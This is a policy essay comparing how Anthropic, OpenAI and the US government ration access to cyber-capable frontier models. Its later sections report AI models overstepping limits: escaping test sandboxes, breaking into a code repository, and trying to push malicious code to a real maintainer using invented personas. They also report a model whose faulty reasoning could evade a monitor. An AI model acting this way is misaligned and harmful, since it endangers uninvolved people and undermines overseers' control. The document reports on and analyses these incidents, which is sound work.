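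OpenAI's action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), argues against limiting access to a small group of defenders. Like other defences of reserved access, it assumes that attackers will catch up before long, and it adds that criminals can already do harm with mid-tier models. It also argues that a country's security depends on many defenders, from banks and cloud companies to local governments. If only a few selected organisations get the best tools, most defenders will be unprepared when attackers catch up. OpenAI concludes that access should come in tiers, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models.

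The point about mid-tier models supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to, because many defensive tasks don't require a model that can write exploits. OpenAI seems to accept this for the smallest defenders. In its plan, it acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to operate such models directly, and proposes to reach them through security companies, sector organisations and programmes supported by CISA. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told federal officials that the company's approach would open advanced tools to local water utilities. He is very unlikely to have meant that most of them would run GPT-5.4-Cyber themselves.

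Objective criteria are also unlikely to be enough to decide who gets access. An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a real person with a real employer, but OpenAI places users in tiers according to "mission need" and "defensive impact", which someone has to judge.

In June OpenAI released a stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber and began letting security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). But researchers with approved access still complained of persistent refusals, and GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of requests on OpenAI's test of advanced requests. In August OpenAI responded with the far more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber and two new tiers. Daybreak Blue offers the general models without their outer filters, and Daybreak Red offers the models trained for security work.

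### One model in a public and a restricted version

Anthropic wrote in its June announcement that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to give the public Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. OpenAI had judged in April that its own safeguards were sufficient for broad release of the models it then had, and probably of stronger future ones. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after its announcement. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company now had more confidence in its guardrails.

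The two statements are less contradictory than they look. In the first, Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but for Fable 5 it knowingly gave up some precision, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, is the same model with some safeguards lifted, and it replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing members. ForkLog reported that both versions cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

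At launch, Fable's classifiers flagged certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers most flagged requests, so an honest user flagged by mistake usually gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. This makes a cautious setting easier to tolerate. Attackers whose requests are flagged usually get an answer from the weaker model too.

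Anthropic has kept this design, apart from an interruption in June when a US export directive suspended access to both models. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In most Claude applications, flagged cyber requests to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8, but flagged biology requests now go to a newer model, Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Companies that build their own products on the model must set up this rerouting themselves. Verification is separate for each field. A security team approved for exploit work is still subject to the full biology safeguards, and life scientists have their own verification programme.

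Anthropic chose Opus 4.8 for cyber requests probably because the newer Opus models have become so capable. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% without safeguards. That is below the 76.3% of Mythos 5.2 but above the 61.7% of Mythos 5.1, a slightly older restricted model that is more expensive than Opus 5.5. Anthropic therefore cannot keep these cyber capabilities from attackers by restricting only the Mythos models, and its verification programme now covers Opus and Sonnet models as well.

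### The best case for each approach

Anthropic's case for starting with a small group is strongest for software that many organisations share. A repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation can protect millions of users, so the first few members provide much of the benefit, while each further member adds some risk of a leak. When Anthropic chose this approach, it did not trust its safeguards to stop misuse of Mythos Preview. Because it could not take back an exploit that an attacker had already used, it had reason to start small and add members later. It has since widened access, first through Glasswing and then through Fable 5 and verification, so it was not limiting access just to keep a valuable product scarce.

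OpenAI's case for broad verification is strongest for work that nobody can do centrally. Microsoft can repair Windows, but it cannot tell a hospital which of the hospital's machines an intruder has entered, or whether the hospital's firewall is set up wrong. Thousands of security teams do such work, and a developer that picks them by hand will overlook most of them. Broad verification also lets an unknown researcher or a small firm qualify without persuading the developer that it matters to 100 million people. And OpenAI can take access away from a user who abuses it.

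These arguments mostly concern different tasks, since far more defenders need help with alerts, malware and repairs than need exploits. Both companies have moved towards giving different levels of access for different tasks. Anthropic opened three verification tiers in October and accepts individuals in the lowest. OpenAI delayed its general model Astra in August after tests showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It also planned to give GPT-6 Cyber to a selected group before opening it to all Daybreak Red customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

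### The programmes in December 2026

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development, imitating attackers |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
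| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding flaws, code review, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit validation, authorised attacks |

OpenAI lets individuals apply for offensive access through Daybreak Red, while Anthropic limits them to Defense Access. Anthropic checks a photo ID and a description of their work, and aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access currently takes at least two weeks. A company applying for its own testing team must name the team, confirm that somebody with authority approves each test in advance, and provide evidence such as security certificates or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work.

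Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic said in October that existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new approval for current models. An organisation that joined in April can therefore skip a review that an equally important newcomer must pass.

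The companies also differ in what each tier unlocks. Every Anthropic tier includes the Mythos models, so a hospital's security team with Defense Access can use the strongest model, though not to build attack tools. OpenAI ties permission more closely to the choice of model. Daybreak Blue leaves the general models' own refusals in place, so users who need exploits have to move to Daybreak Red for a Cyber model. This difference may hardly matter to someone who analyses malware, but it can matter a good deal to a maintainer who wants an exploit to confirm a bug report, because Anthropic reserves exploit development for Red Team Access and above.

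Monitoring is a condition of membership in both programmes. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data and, by default, has people review requests that its automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption from retention can keep it for work on their own systems. OpenAI warns that its more permissive models may not be available to customers who want none of their data retained. It also compares suspicious activity with intelligence about known attackers, and can reduce a user's quota, require a new login, or move the user to a lower tier. Retention creates a risk for defenders, because the stored conversations can describe flaws they have not yet repaired.

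Even when the user is honest, the model may do something the user never authorised. Over the summer, OpenAI's 5.6 models escaped from test environments and broke into part of a large online code repository, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added checks on whether the model's actions match the user's authorisation, and by default it accepts requests from customers' software only if they come from approved networks. In tests that OpenAI designed itself, run without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, International Business Times reports. A busy security team may start thousands of runs, so some could still go out of bounds at the lower rate.

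Anthropic is fairly open about whom it may turn away. It considers whether a country's laws could force an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria can exclude competent defenders because of where they are or whom they work for. OpenAI speaks of extending access to democratic allies, and in April it began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) so that they could apply.

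The most restricted models go mainly to organisations that already have strong security teams. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were founding partners of Glasswing and are also among the early GPT-5.6-Cyber customers named by The Hacker News (2026). Some security researchers with less access complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

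Small operators may lack the staff to use any tier. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Mythos on a client's behalf or build it into defensive products, as long as the client cannot prompt the model directly. Claude Security customers cannot prompt it directly either. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security in August, and OpenAI's Daybreak subsidies total $1 billion in credits.

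## The case for government access first

Unlike the developers' programmes, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, rests on the idea that the government should see the most capable models before other defenders do and should help choose who gets them next. These are separate powers, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

### What officials know and developers don't

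A water company might serve a small town and the naval base beside it. Anthropic would very likely not have picked it for Project Glasswing, which favoured organisations that far more people depend on. OpenAI might accept the water company into its programme, but only if someone on the company's staff knew about it and had time to apply. An intelligence agency, however, may know that foreign hackers have already been inside the company's network, and the navy knows which of the base's operations depend on water.

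The government could act on this knowledge by giving the developer the company's name without explaining why. Threat intelligence therefore supports letting the government nominate defenders, but it supports letting the government veto them only in special cases, such as when officials know that foreign spies have broken into an applicant's network and would also get access to the model.

The government is also responsible for national defence. If attackers shut down a power grid, officials must deal with the consequences and answer to Congress, the courts and voters for their choices. A developer answers mainly to its owners and has a commercial reason to favour large customers. OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument. It wants Washington to make evaluations of advanced systems mandatory, and one of its executives told Politico that no lab should make such decisions unilaterally, according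 to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. Some work may belong to the state alone. Paul Lyons, a Pentagon cyber official, told a conference in May that companies could take over parts of his department's mission but that a "warfighter" would have to do others, MeriTalk reports. At the same event, a White House official conceded that companies' abilities and insight often outpace those of governments. Officials may therefore need the developer's help to understand the capabilities they receive.

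Governments also run systems that outsiders cannot examine. NDTV's *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*, a Reuters story from July, reports that CISA was using Mythos to search the government's own code. Two people familiar with the work said the audits had already uncovered many vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how serious the flaws were or how much code CISA had covered. Still, no Glasswing company would have done this work for its own reasons.

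These arguments explain why the government should have access, but not why it should come first. CISA could search federal code on the same day that Microsoft searches Windows. The best reason for going first is that officials need to know what a model can do before they can sensibly help choose defenders. But the government could already find this out through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models before release under 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations by then. The order added a central role for the National Security Agency (NSA) and gave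 the government a say in who gets access next.

### What the order provides

Section 2(c)(iii) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defenders who would struggle to get access by themselves. CISA had 30 days to issue directives and guidance to "facilitate access" to security tools. The intended users are government bodies at every level and the operators of critical infrastructure, and the order gives local utilities, community banks and hospitals in rural areas as examples. The tools include, "where appropriate", covered frontier models, the order's term for models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

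CISA doesn't own any of these models, and its binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies, so it cannot make a developer serve a hospital. The order provides no new money. The only grants it mentions are for applicants who develop AI tools to detect flaws, which doesn't help a utility that wants to use one. A utility that gets nothing cannot sue, because the order creates no enforceable rights. CISA had 30 days to help operators get covered models, but officials had 60 days to decide which models were covered.

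Section 3(b) deals with the developers. It calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to select those partners, so as to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

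Section 3(c) adds that none of this authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

As Just Security points out, the framework places the government's 30 days before release to trusted partners, not just before public release as some press reports suggested, and it sets no length for the partners' early access. A developer could comply by giving the partners a single day. It could also agree with the government to limit a model to the government and these partners indefinitely. For a bank or a software company, the partners' period matters more than the government's 30 days, because that is when it can use the model before the public does.

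An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The signed order cut the period to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Officials changed little else of substance, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

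If Sacks is right, the government's month overlaps with preparations that a company would make anyway, and other defenders lose nothing. But if the model is ready for those defenders, each day of exclusive government access delays them by a day. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models are eight months behind. On that estimate, 30 days would use up about an eighth of the defenders' lead, and 90 days more than a third. The delay might be worthwhile if officials used the time to repair their own systems or to find partners that a developer would have missed.

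### Which agencies got Mythos

The government's handling of Mythos Preview gives some reason for doubt. In late April the NSA and CAISI had the model but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), which described a "patchwork" of agencies with access. CISA should have come first for protecting infrastructure, since it is the agency that warns and helps operators. The administration had spent the previous year reducing CISA's capacity, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found it unclear whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get the model.

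Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* reports that CISA received full access around 10 June, about nine weeks after Glasswing began, and that the White House had still not set clear parameters for using it. That wait was more than twice as long as the period the order reserves for the government. During it, CISA was poorly placed to help a rural hospital obtain the model.

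Other agencies had similar trouble. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) reports that chief information officers, who run the agencies' computer systems, were frustrated with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity for the White House. Some could not get Mythos, and others did not know how they were supposed to use it. One person spoke of a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic. In early May, with no White House guidance, Anthropic briefed the officers itself. Another person defended the office, which had sometimes lobbied for wider access, and pointed out that agencies with the model would still have to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it.

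In April the White House also rejected Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more organisations access to the model through Glasswing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials had security concerns, but they also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve more users without limiting the government's own access. Here the government's interest as a customer conflicted with its duty to protect everyone else. Anthropic did not expand the project until June.

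The NSA has moved faster than the civilian agencies. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not say which companies had agreed or whether any had provided an unreleased system. "Access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government facility, or testing the security of classified networks.

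The NSA defends American military networks and spies on foreign ones. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has used Mythos to test defences around US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. If the NSA found a flaw during its 30 days in a product that both American utilities and the Chinese military use, it would have a reason to tell the maker and a reason to keep quiet. Section 3 of the order does not require the agency to report the flaw and leaves the decision to its existing rules. CISA has no foreign intelligence mission, so giving it the model first would largely avoid this conflict.

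Outsiders can say little about what the NSA has gained from Mythos. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports both accounts and describes how the government interrupted such testing. When an export directive in June forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, parts of the NSA lost access too. These reportedly included its red teams, whose authority to use Mythos came through Glasswing. The NSA may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements. Later that month, according to GovCon Wire, the Commerce Department let approved "trusted partners" use Mythos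 5 again, but did not say how many there were or how it had chosen them.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to the sequence in the order, although officials had not yet finished the framework. On 26 June the company began a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI limited the preview to a few trusted partners and said it had told the government who they were. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet but only trusted partners* cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners.

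OpenAI's wording leaves open who chose the partners. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Park in *The Federal Gate*. That sounds more like a veto than a joint selection. The partners' names were not public, so outsiders could not tell whether they included any hospitals or utilities.

The restricted preview lasted 13 days. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI began offering the model to the general public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release. According to Fortune (2026), the company had accepted the preview as the quickest route to a wide release but did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

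It is hard to tell how freely OpenAI agreed, because two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its best models. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that this example made companies afraid to refuse a voluntary scheme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues the same, and adds that not even the administration seems to know which standards a company must meet before it can release such a model widely. OpenAI's short delay is therefore weak evidence that the next delay would also be short.

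### When the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Government access to a commercial model also depends on the government and the company agreeing on how it may be used. In February Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign companies suspected of helping spies, according to NDTV. Trump also wrote that every federal agency should stop using Anthropic's products.

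The courts have disagreed about whether the government may do this. A judge blocked the blacklisting in March, and in August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had issued under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

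The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models is a security risk. That concern could apply to other developers, because any company that runs a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off. An agency that relies on such a model has to trust the developer not to do either in a dispute.

The dispute did not affect all defenders equally. The NSA belongs to the department that blacklisted Anthropic, yet it obtained exceptions and was using Mythos by April. The White House was still discussing access for the rest of the government with the company in mid-April, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). It is unclear how much of the later delay came from the dispute, since the cuts at CISA and the lack of guidance would have slowed things anyway. But the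 dispute, which was about weapons and surveillance, probably held up some work that neither side objected to, such as checking civilian agencies' code.

Having several suppliers would reduce this risk. In June a separate national security directive encouraged the government to avoid depending on one company, and in August OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers through an approved service. An agency that can use either company's models can keep working if it loses its preferred tool in a dispute.

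### Favouritism

The order never defines "trusted partner" and gives no criteria for becoming one. Just Security argues that this invites patronage, because officials could reward allies with early access and leading developers could use the government's approval to keep out competitors. It notes that the law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of selection. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the White House finished the framework in early August but did not plan to publish it, the thresholds or the list of partners, and smaller AI labs objected.

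Supporters of a government role can reply that private selection has the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI gave early access to some of the same large security firms, and a small competitor that either company turns away has little recourse. A law could require officials to publish their criteria, report to Congress and defend refusals in court. Conner himself accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review as safeguards. Anthropic took a similar position when it lost the right to offer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, arguing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute, according to Defense Mirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

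This is a good argument for a scheme that the United States does not yet have. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. Anthropic publishes what applicants to each of its tiers must show, so its selection is currently more transparent than the government's. The order's stated purpose for joint selection is secure innovation and safer infrastructure, which would be hard to use as a reason for selecting a political party. But the order creates no enforceable rights, so a rejected applicant could not hold officials to that purpose.

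Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public list of partners would show attackers which organisations to steal from. The government could still publish its criteria, the number of partners in each sector and its usual grounds for refusal. It could also limit its role to nominating defenders, and veto an applicant only when it has evidence that the applicant is compromised. Officials could then still help a favoured company gain access, but they would find it much harder to exclude a critic or a competitor.

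### Allied governments

For countries other than the United States, government access first means that a foreign government gets access before they do. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (August 2026) reported that it was unclear whether any allied government could qualify as a trusted partner, and that the European Union declined to comment.

Britain's closest equivalent to American pre-release access is its AI Security Institute, which evaluates models' abilities and the risk of misuse. Its work is closer to CAISI's than to the NSA's. Even this testing has depended on the US government. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release but dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

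Other allies have gone directly to the developers, through Glasswing or OpenAI's briefings for the Five Eyes countries. These arrangements are fragile as well. The June directive barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for every customer in response (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Ten days after the directive, the Five Eyes alliance warned that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months.

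An ally benefits when an American company repairs software that both countries use, but the American government has little reason to nominate, for example, a Danish power company. If the Danish government wants that company to have a model early, it will probably have to negotiate directly with the developer and hope that the American government does not object.

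## The case against reserved capabilities

Under reserved access, a company or a government decides which defenders get the strongest models. One group of critics objects because it wants many more defenders to have these models. Another objects because it doubts that anyone, including the developers, should be running them yet.

### Companies as gatekeepers

On 3 June 2026, the day after Trump signed the executive order, a panel of security and policy specialists discussed who should control access to models like Mythos. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) reports that they broadly agreed that AI companies' internal deliberations are not enough for a problem of national security. Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, argued that access decisions affect the public interest and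 that private companies should not make them alone. He called for "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process", like the one the security industry developed in the 1990s for coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Under that practice, a researcher who finds a flaw first tells the software's maker privately, which gives the maker time to write a patch, and later publishes the details, so the maker cannot keep the flaw secret forever.

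Garg's comparison suggests some useful rules. Developers could publish a date by which each level of access will widen, much as disclosure has a deadline, and an outside body could hear appeals from rejected applicants. But the comparison doesn't help much in choosing which defenders get access. A flaw in Windows is reported to Microsoft first, but a model that can search almost any software for flaws has no obvious first user. A public process would still have to rank a telephone company against a hospital. Anthropic has since met part of Garg's demand by publishing what applicants to each tier must show, though it still decides most applications itself.

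Axios also points to a commercial motive. Selective access lets developers sell frightening capabilities to approved customers while keeping them from criminals, and both companies were considering stock market listings at the time. Security firms, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. A developer that admits one firm and turns away its rival can therefore shift customers to the firm it admits.

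*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the restriction cost the company money. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but made none generally available until June. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up much of the company's lead of several months over competitors, and that many companies secured their systems in the meantime, though he doesn't say how many. This is a fairly good answer to the charge of greed, but it doesn't address the charge of undue power, because a company can give up revenue and still have too much influence over which security firms succeed.

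### Defenders who are not on the list

Jay Harmon, who runs the consultancy BorderHawk, told the same panel that rural and small telecom providers are especially exposed because attackers will find and exploit flaws much faster. He also expects people to build offshoots of existing models that are weaker than the best ones but "plenty powerful enough to wreak havoc". Small providers would then face those attackers without the tools that Glasswing's founding members have. Anthropic also excludes individuals, including independent researchers, from its offensive tiers. An American order can cut off access for firms outside the United States overnight, as happened in June.

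A large supplier's patches also protect its small customers, but they don't cover software that only one provider uses. Garg's argument weakens the complaint more. He said that an organisation can benefit from a frontier model only if it can run the model, validate its findings, decide what to fix first and patch at scale, and that many organisations cannot do all of this. A village telephone company with one technician, for example, would gain little from an unrestricted model on the day of its release.

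Exclusion therefore probably does most harm to organisations in the middle, which have a competent security team but are not prominent enough for a developer to notice. Verification has improved their position since spring, when Anthropic chose members by how many people an attack could affect. Amy Robertson, an engineer at the defence contractor MITRE, told the panel that whoever gets a model early should be able to act on the findings and share the lessons widely. Her advice is more useful for the smallest organisations than open access would be.

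### The argument for open release

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, goes further than Garg. It wants the market to determine access, rather than a better process by which developers or officials choose defenders.

R Street's commentary, written while the June export directive was in force, argues that a model only finds flaws that already exist. Attackers can exploit these flaws, but defenders can remove them permanently, so R Street expects defence to benefit if as many defenders as possible search for them. It adds that attackers already have models that find many of these flaws, so restricting the best models mostly delays defenders who weren't selected for access. R Street also expects restriction to damage the industry, because companies that need officials' favour will spend money on lawyers and public relations instead of research.

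The claim about attackers' models rests largely on tests by Aisle, a start-up that sells vulnerability repair. Aisle gave eight cheap open-weight models the code containing the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found. All eight detected it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. R Street also cites CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6, which is publicly available, scored 66.6% on it, and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%.

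These results do not fully support R Street's argument. Aisle gave its models the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it among hundreds of files. R Street also does not report how often the small models raise false alarms on sound code, which someone would have to check. Attackers must also turn the flaws they find into working exploits. Opus 4.6 fails about twice as often as Mythos Preview on CyberGym, but in Anthropic's Firefox experiment only Mythos Preview regularly produced working exploits.

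The argument is also in tension with itself, because the harm to unlisted defenders depends on how much better Mythos is than cheap open models. If those models are nearly as good, restricting Mythos does little harm to unlisted defenders, who can download them instead. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* carries a headline reporting that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM 5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai to defend itself against an attack by AI agents. If Mythos is much better, unlisted defenders lose a lot, but so do attackers who cannot get it.

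R Street could resolve this by pointing out that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find nearly all of them. A mediocre model could then be enough for attackers even if defenders need the best one. This would be a good argument for wide access to tools that find flaws, but a weaker one for wide access to tools that write exploits, where attackers' models seem to be further behind and many defenders have less to gain.

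R Street gives the example of a bank and an attacker that have the same model. The bank has the advantage because it can scan its source code directly and continuously, while the attacker cannot see that code. This advantage applies to programs the bank wrote itself. Banks and utilities also run a lot of software from suppliers, whose source code they may never see, and open-source software that attackers can read just as easily. The bank also has to fix a flaw before the attacker uses it.

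R Street also objects that the June directive, which was meant to keep Anthropic's models from malicious foreigners, shut out every defender. But the directive covered the generally available Fable 5 as well as the restricted Mythos 5, so releasing a model publicly on the developer's own servers did not protect defenders' access. Only an open-weight model or a second supplier would have done that, and R Street doesn't propose that Anthropic publish its models' weights.

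Some supporters of rapid access also distrust the government's role. Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, told the June panel that China is three to six months behind and that adversaries will have this technology within months whatever the United States does. He warned that a future administration could turn the order's voluntary review into an approval process like the one for new medicines. He at least partly disagrees with Garg, because a public process needs somebody to run it.

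Competition has already softened some of the restrictions. In September, Anthropic released versions of Fable and Mythos that addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This somewhat supports R Street's faith in the market, but customers can push a developer towards weaker safeguards as easily as towards more accurate ones.

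### Doubts about the models themselves

Critics who distrust the models argue that adding users would only put an unreliable tool in more places. Their best evidence comes from a July 2026 test in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs, out of 122, in which a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

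The test conditions made this more likely. AISI allowed internet access, switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and never told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within the rules, but models overstepped in runs with sound instructions too. AISI stresses that the public does not get models in this configuration. That is less reassuring for vetted defenders, because Glasswing members received Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

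In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They added notes to the model's record of its work, saying or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more notes, Mythos 5 agreed more often, when asked, that an attack would harm somebody, but it attacked just as often. When the record also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A plain prohibition helps a great deal, but a company could not rely on it to prevent attacks.

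Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. Mythos 5 seems to have this problem badly. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Those replays started from one chosen moment in a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% figure is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in ordinary work. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, but they suspect this is partly because it more often thought it was being tested.

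Anthropic replies that its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But Järviniemi and colleagues describe a separate incident during Anthropic's own testing in which one of the company's monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

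### Outside reviewers and worried staff

Critics can also point to Anthropic's own risk rating. In August the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Misalignment here means that a model pursues something other than what its developer or user intends. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the rating for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that "low" is correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

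This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. The verdict of "low" risk should not reassure a power company much, because the review was about catastrophic harm. A model too limited to cause a catastrophe may still be able to cut off a town's electricity. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, it could rise with each more capable model.

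The developers' unreleased models are already much more capable than their public ones. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

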